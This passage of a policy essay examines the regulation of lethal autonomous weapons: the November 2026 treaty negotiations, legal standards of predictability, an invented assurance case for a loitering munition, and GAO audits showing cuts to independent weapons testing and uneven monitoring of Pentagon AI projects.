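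The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and that each state would carry out legal reviews according to its existing duties. Turkey, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I. Membership is a poor guide to practice. Ukraine's delegate observed that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews, while some that have joined have none.

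### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to turn this work into a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States and Russia could each block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

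The proposal grew weaker during the final night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the mandate changed from negotiating a protocol to negotiating an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty and relied partly on other people's accounts of closed meetings, but the outcome is not in doubt. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

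The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", and the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Until at least the end of 2028, each state will probably go on judging for itself whether its weapons are predictable enough.

### Whether a failure rate is enough

The argument for a strict requirement can be set out in five steps:

1. Before an attack, a person has to judge whether it will comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution.
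2. To judge this, the person needs a forecast of what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby.
3. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.
4. For some weapons in some places, no available evidence makes up for this ignorance.
5. It is therefore unlawful to launch those weapons in those places.

Few governments openly deny that people must make the legal judgement. The ICRC has pointed out that in 2023 the UN experts agreed that control over these weapons was needed to comply with all three rules. But governments disagree about how long one judgement can remain valid. Turkey told the experts that human judgement does not require constant control over every phase of a weapon's use. That is reasonable for a munition that searches for 20 minutes. But if it searched a road for a month, refugees might be using that road by the time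 it attacked.

Supporters of a statistical standard mainly dispute the second step. A gunner who fires 100 shells at a trench can't say where any one of them will land, but knows roughly how they will scatter. The law allows such fire, so it cannot require a commander to foresee the exact effect of each shot. Supporters argue that the commander knows enough if the munition hits the wrong vehicle less often than other lawful weapons do.

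This argument works against anyone who demands to know in advance which tank the munition will strike, but it depends on having the right statistics. Gunners have tables for different ranges, charges and winds, and the enemy cannot change where a shell lands by repainting a truck. The munition's error rate rose from 1% over desert to 40% over villages, and it is unknown over types of terrain that nobody has tested.

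The dispute is therefore largely about the evidence required in the fourth step. Either side could approve the munition for a stretch of desert like the one where it was tested, and reject it for an unfamiliar town. They would still disagree about the cases in between, and about who has to prove what. The Red Cross would keep a weapon out of use until someone shows that its effects are foreseeable, while a force that is losing a war may prefer to use it until someone shows otherwise.

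### The comparison with soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that human soldiers are unpredictable. Nobody can predict exactly what a frightened 19-year-old with a rifle will do at a checkpoint. These defenders argue that if the law allows armies to deploy such soldiers, it should also allow them to deploy machines that make fewer mistakes.

There are good reasons to treat soldiers differently from weapons. Regan and Davidovic, following Roff and Danks (2018), distinguish two kinds of trust. People can trust a tool because it has worked as expected, and they can trust a person in a situation new to both of them because they know the person's values. A soldier who has never come across a wedding convoy will probably understand why it would be wrong to shoot at it, whereas a recogniser that wasn't trained on such convoys will only compute scores for labels such as "tank"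 and "truck".

Commanders can also question soldiers. Before a patrol, a sergeant can ask each soldier what they would do if a car failed to stop, and can correct a wrong answer in a few words, whereas correcting a neural network takes new data, retraining and another round of tests. After an incident, soldiers sometimes lie or misremember, but investigators can compare their accounts.

Predictability also matters for punishment. The prospect of a trial can deter a soldier but not software. Peru and Mozambique told the UN group that responsibility cannot pass to machines, so it has to stay with people such as the commander. But it would be hard to punish a commander fairly for a strike that nobody could have foreseen, and the less predictable the weapon, the more often commanders will have that defence.

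Finally, a hundred munitions running the same software may all make the same mistake in the same haze. A hundred soldiers are less likely to do so because they see the scene from different positions and with different experience. Soldiers can still share errors. Patriot crews in 2003 shared training that taught them to trust the computer, and obedience can spread one bad order through a whole unit, although a soldier can at least object.

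Machines are in some ways more predictable than soldiers. Testers can show a recogniser 10,000 pictures under controlled conditions, and every copy will then behave like the one they tested, whereas no army can test a recruit at 10,000 checkpoints. Software also doesn't panic or take revenge. Since soldiers are unpredictable, it is unreasonable to demand perfect foresight of a machine's behaviour. But a machine and a soldier with the same average error rate are not necessarily equally acceptable, because the machine's errors may be more concentrated and harder to correct during a battle.

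### Being unpredictable to the enemy

A weapon that always behaves the same way is easier to defeat. Suppose a munition can approach its search area along four routes, and the enemy has one gun that can cover only one of them. If the munition always takes the same route, the enemy can place the gun there every time. If it picks a route at random, the gun is in the right place only one time in four. The commander can't predict the route either, but can check beforehand that all four avoid a nearby town.

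Randomness of this kind causes little legal difficulty because the route can vary without changing what the munition attacks. The conflict is sharper for a system valued for inventing tactics that nobody expected, since its own commander will not have expected them either. Fixed limits on area, time and type of target can preserve some of the foresight the law requires, but the enemy can learn those limits, so a commander who accepts them gives up some military advantage.

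### An assurance case for one munition

An assurance case is a written argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. British safety cases are one type. In a short, invented case for the loitering munition, the main claim is that the weapon will hit something other than an armoured vehicle on no more than 3 missions in 100. The claim covers munitions running a particular software version, launched by day over open steppe at an armoured column seen within the past hour.

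| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition stays inside its search area | A proof about the program that enforces the boundary | The program can override the rest of the software | Jamming may make the position error larger than the proof assumes |
| It chooses the right vehicle in test conditions | 299 trials on many days and sites, with no wrong strike | They rule out an error rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence | The trials may have been too alike |
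| The mission resembles the trials | Drone pictures of the area and a weather report | Terrain, light and vehicle types match | New paint, netting or decoys |
| Crews launch only in the stated conditions | Exercises in which crews refused 57 of 60 unsuitable missions | They recognise most unsuitable missions | Crews may take more risks in battle |
| Someone will notice if performance declines | Analysts check the last picture from each strike | Repeated mistakes should become visible | Jamming may block most of the pictures |

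The argument is weakest where it assumes that the mission resembles the trials, because this depends partly on the enemy. Suppose the munition makes a mistake on 1% of missions if the conditions match and on 40% if they don't, and the assessor is 90% sure that they match. The expected error rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049,

or about 5%, so the case fails to support its main claim. Ten times as many flawless trials might cut the 1% to 0.1%, but the total would still be 4.1%. If a second drone photographed the column just before launch, and this made the assessor 99% sure of a match, the total would fall to 1.4%. The force should therefore spend its money on the second drone, and make its pictures a condition of every launch.

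The same calculation can set an expiry date for the approval. Suppose that each week there is a 2% chance that the enemy adopts camouflage that defeats the recogniser without analysts noticing. After two weeks, the assessor's confidence in a match has dropped from 99% to 95.1%, and the expected error rate has reached 2.9%. After three weeks, the error rate is 3.7%, over the limit. The approval should therefore lapse after two weeks unless testers have tried the munition on new pictures of enemy vehicles. It should lapse immediately if anyone changes the software.

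All these percentages are judgements, and another assessor might say 5% instead of 2%. Writing them down at least lets a reviewer see which ones matter. An official also has to choose and defend the limit of 3 in 100, since no treaty sets one.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the safety case. People could easily assume the same of a munition that has proved popular in battle. One remedy is to pay an independent team to look for reasons the case is wrong.

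### Approving one task at a time

The evidence is usually stronger for some of a system's tasks than for others, so an armed force can approve those tasks first. Regan and Davidovic endorse this gradual approach, which resembles the junior-doctor model that Porter and colleagues proposed. For the munition, the force might first approve flights that only search and report, then attacks that an operator confirms, and only later attacks on armoured vehicles without confirmation.

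Each stage can produce evidence for the next if the munition records its choice of target before the operator answers. This evidence is imperfect because the operator judging those choices may be wrong and commanders will have picked the easier missions first.

Regan and Davidovic also want testers to compare an AI-enabled weapon with the alternatives, including a human. A munition that hits the wrong object on 3 missions in 100 may be the better choice if artillery would harm civilians on 6 in 100. If a piloted drone would harm civilians on only 1 in 100, and its radio link works, the rule of precaution favours using the drone. Regan and Davidovic accept that armed forces may have to tolerate some risk of failure rather than try to eliminate it, provided that the system fails in ways that do little harm.

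Regan and Davidovic worry that a rival's progress could persuade a state to skip such checks. Nobody can tell from the outside of a drone how much its software does, so states may assume the worst and rush their own weapons into service. Regan and Davidovic suggest that governments publish their general testing procedures and perhaps let outsiders watch demonstrations. They acknowledge that this could help an enemy build more reliable weapons. But describing test methods reveals much less than publishing test results, and more reliable enemy weapons are less likely to hit civilians by mistake.

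*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons are not a distinct class, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Some autonomous functions, such as planning a robot's path, are uncontroversial, while others, such as recognising a person's face in order to attack, are deeply controversial. It concludes that regulators should assess each capability separately.

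They propose two databases. A public, international one would list each capability with its uses, programming techniques and known risks. Developers would also keep a mostly secret database for each system, with 11 headings covering the system's components and the questions to ask at every stage from design to deployment. In their facial-recognition example, the testing questions include whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise would fool it.

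This approach would cover software that recommends targets to people. Such software can also lead to civilian deaths, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. The databases contain questions and risks but no pass marks, so they don't establish how predictable a capability must be. Capabilities also affect one another, and a system with 12 of them has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three. Conn and colleagues ask developers to record these interactions, but developers can record only those that somebody has noticed. For example, a force might approve the munition's recogniser for flights of 20 minutes and later approve a better battery that allows two hours. Each approval could be sound, but the munition would now scan about six times as many civilian vehicles on each flight.

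## Are the required tests and monitoring being carried out?

Rules about evidence are useful only if somebody gathers the evidence. Some evidence cannot yet be gathered. For example, no one knows how to forecast reliably how a recognition system will respond to unfamiliar camouflage, and only research can change that. But armed forces do know how to send an independent tester to a trial, or decide who will monitor a system after it enters service. If they fail to do these things, they can fix the problem with staff, money and orders.

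The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found many failures of this avoidable kind in 2025 and 2026, while the Pentagon's leaders were demanding faster fielding. Its findings cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether Ukraine, Israel or China does better or worse. Britain's Ministry of Defence has rules on checking AI systems, but the existence of those rules is not evidence that people follow them.

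### Cuts to the independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether American weapons have been adequately tested in realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests, but by law DOT&E must approve the test plans for every major programme. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence gun that failed its tests, according to a letter to the Pentagon published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

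In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He expected this to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30.

For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials between January and June 2026. Some posts have come back, since the auditors' breakdown by unit adds up to 45 in January 2026. The list of programmes the office oversees shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Dividing programmes by authorised posts gives a rough measure of workload:

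- 265 / 126 = 2.1 before the cuts
- 173 / 30 = 5.8 just after them
- 173 / 45 = 3.8 by January 2026

The posts include administrators but not military staff, so actual workloads differ from these figures, but the number of programmes per post has clearly grown even though the list is a third shorter. Not every removal from the list meant a loss of needed oversight. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, and the office had decided that it no longer needed to watch others.

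The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that has defeated many drones in Ukraine. The officers also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on the Institute for Defense Analyses' contract to manage the data. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This is a prediction, not a count of faulty weapons, and their colleagues' recent job losses may have influenced it, but the officers are best placed to know what they no longer have time to check.

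Oversight is most limited on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route meant to complete prototyping or fielding within five years. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to widen that oversight. The services may still test the other 95 or so themselves. But the action officers feared that a service could choose the fast track to avoid operational tests, and in July 2026 GAO reported that use of the route was growing and that some programmes had started on it with immature technology. These figures cover all weapons, not only autonomous ones.

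The office also used to publish yearly reports on how major weapons had performed in tests, but by the end of July 2026 it had removed all of them from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, describes how Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. They argue that the law requires an unclassified version even when the full report is secret. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government accountability, has put copies of the old reports online, but these cannot replace reports on the systems now entering service.

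### Ten AI projects

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in October 2026. The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and language-model agents. Officials answered between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

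| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The four officials who had found no risks may deserve more attention than the six who reported some, because a team that looks for risks will usually find them. The three who did not know about monitoring are a clearer sign of trouble, because deciding who will monitor a system requires no new science. The department's operational testing manual had required a monitoring plan since December 2024, though some of the ten projects may have fallen outside its scope, and some were at an early stage.

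Carrying out monitoring does not guarantee that it will work. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, found gaps in standards, in data sharing and in what organisations can see of their own systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems*. The seven officials who expected monitoring may still face these gaps.

Four officials also said that their projects had no requirements aligned with the department's "Responsible AI" tenets, six principles from 2021 that call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

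As the auditors say, ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% across the department. The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, so they don't reflect any changes it has made.

The audit has firmer evidence about the people meant to help such projects. The division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest. The council where the department's components share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers had other priorities. Officials in four components said the council could have helped with difficulties they had during that gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the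 department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the shortage of staff. NPR found that the department had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit came out.

### Testers who arrive late

Even a fully staffed test office would struggle if it saw each system only when the design was finished. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which took from August 2023 to December 2025, auditors compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices they had observed at leading companies:

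- involving testers from the start
- testing in repeated short cycles
- giving testers digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product that engineers keep up to date
- asking users for feedback throughout

They also visited three test organisations and read the documents of eight weapons programmes. The policies for software and urgent needs included parts of these practices. The policies for the fast track and the largest programmes, which together account for most weapons spending, largely lacked them.

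A tester involved early could read the requirement for the loitering munition before the makers have collected any training pictures. The tester might notice that the munition has to work at dusk and ask for pictures taken at dusk. If the tester first sees the munition in its final trials, fixing the same problem requires new pictures, retraining and another round of trials.

The auditors assessed policies but not guidance, because guidance is not mandatory. Much of the Pentagon's detailed advice on testing autonomous systems is guidance, including the 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is also guidance, offered as the test community's current consensus. Programme managers can therefore choose not to use the methods the department recommends.

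The department accepted seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

### The order to move faster

In November 2025 Hegseth told the department to reduce oversight of testing and simplify its requirements. The AI strategy he signed in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

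The board therefore cannot cancel the test office's legal duty to approve test plans for major programmes. But Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are department policies, not statutes, so the strategy's wording would apparently allow the board to waive their requirements too, including the duty to monitor a weapon after fielding.

The strategy also calls for contracts that let the department deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Whether that leaves enough time for testing depends on how low a failure rate the testers need to show. To show with 95% confidence that a planning agent produces an unacceptable plan less than 1 time in 100, they would need 299 acceptable plans in a row. If an experienced officer takes two hours to judge each plan, that is 598 hours of work, which five officers could finish in 20 working days of six hours. Showing a rate below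 1 in 1,000 in the same time would take fifty officers. The department would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026. In November he issued guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, according to the same article.

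President Trump's own instructions are more mixed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It also orders them to use testing to ensure that their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Secretary of War had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which he must then review every year. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The president also wants a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

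Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways, and both readings have merit because they compare it with different earlier policies. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compares it with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced and describes a shift from governance first to adoption first. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) finds it more cautious than the administration's light regulation of 2025. The memorandum's practical effect will depend on the new test methods and on whether anyone has time to apply them.

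The memorandum defines robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers do not know how to demonstrate this. They can try a few such conditions, but they have no evidence about the rest. More staff would certainly help with the 95 fast-track efforts that nobody in the test office oversees, but would not solve this problem.

### Whether delay is the greater risk

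The Pentagon's case, as set out in the strategy, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The argument is that an enemy is improving its own systems in the meantime, so troops who wait for a better-tested weapon fight with a worse one. Fielding also provides evidence that a test range cannot, such as how well a recogniser works against the camouflage in use that month. The strategy therefore calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

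Delay does have a cost, and sometimes it is the larger one. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save five soldiers a month, and a thorough test would hold it back for three months. Waiting costs 15 lives. If there is a 10% chance that the gun has a fault that the test would find and that would otherwise kill 50 people, the test saves

0.10 × 50 = 5 lives on average,

and the force should field the gun at once. If the chance is 40%, the test saves 20 lives and the force should wait. The two options are equal at 30%.

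The Pentagon's general rule therefore cannot be right for every weapon. Someone has to estimate the chance of a serious fault, and people who have tested similar guns are the most likely to do this well. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although the soldiers who gain from early fielding may not be the people a faulty gun kills. The force could also field the gun immediately over open desert, with an operator approving each shot, while testers continue to work on its use near airports.

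The critics' best reply is that use in the field teaches an armed force about errors only if someone records the system's decisions, finds out which were wrong and reports them. Three of the ten officials could not say whether anyone would monitor their projects. The strategy requires measures of success, but it names only speed of deployment, use of the system and impact on the mission. If staff officers used a planning agent every day because it was quick, nobody could tell from the usage figures that 1 plan in 50 relied on an invented report. Impact on the mission is a better measure, but the department would still have to count mistakes as well as successes.

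How much time testing adds is also disputed. Programme managers often blame their delays on problems found in tests. In the December 2025 audit, GAO replied that the plans were usually unrealistic from the start, and called testing the "canary in the coal mine". The Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first working capability, compared with 10 years in 2019. Cutting tests from the end of a programme saves little time if the delay began with an optimistic design. The auditors and the strategy both favour short cycles of trial and correction. The auditors want testers included in those cycles, which seems the better way to gain speed, because an error found in the first month is cheaper to fix than one found after thousands of copies are in the field.

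### What vendors control

Independent testers also need information that often belongs to the company that built the system. Air Force officials told the auditors that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post summarising the October audit.

A tester who cannot see the training data may overrate a system without knowing it. Suppose testers try the munition's recogniser on 1,000 pictures, and 400 of them happen to have been in its training set. If it is right on 99% of the pictures it has seen before and 80% of the others, its score is

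0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.876,

or about 88%, although on new pictures it manages only 80%. With a list of the training pictures, the testers could remove the overlap in minutes. This is a contract problem, not a scientific one, and the time to solve it is before the government signs. In an April 2026 review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, GAO recommended that the agencies require their officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically. All four agreed. Until they do, each new team may have to find out for itself which rights to data and testing it should have asked for.

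The two policies of 2026 address parts of this. The January strategy requires systems to have open interfaces and enough documentation for another company to replace a component. That helps testers connect their instruments, but it does not entitle them to the training data. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes is valuable to testers because an unannounced update from a vendor could make their results out of date.

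Even the government's own test results can be hard to access. The two months without data in 2025 happened because a contractor managed the central data store. The auditors suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own.

### What Congress can require

Congress has already tried to protect the test office through the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting this requirement. In August 2026 they asked the department 26 questions, including what analysis the cuts were based on and how it will test the programmes that have left the list.

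The June audit raises the question of whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, and whether its director has enough authority over staffing. In October the auditors said Congress should consider ordering the department to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI staff and cooperation, which were still open in May.

The Barrier Removal Board could not waive a testing duty written into law, as it could one in another guidebook, because it can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. But Congress changes laws slowly, and a law that prescribed a particular method might soon be out of date. It would be safer for the law to require that an independent office review the evidence for each system and that somebody monitor the system in service, and to let testers choose the methods.
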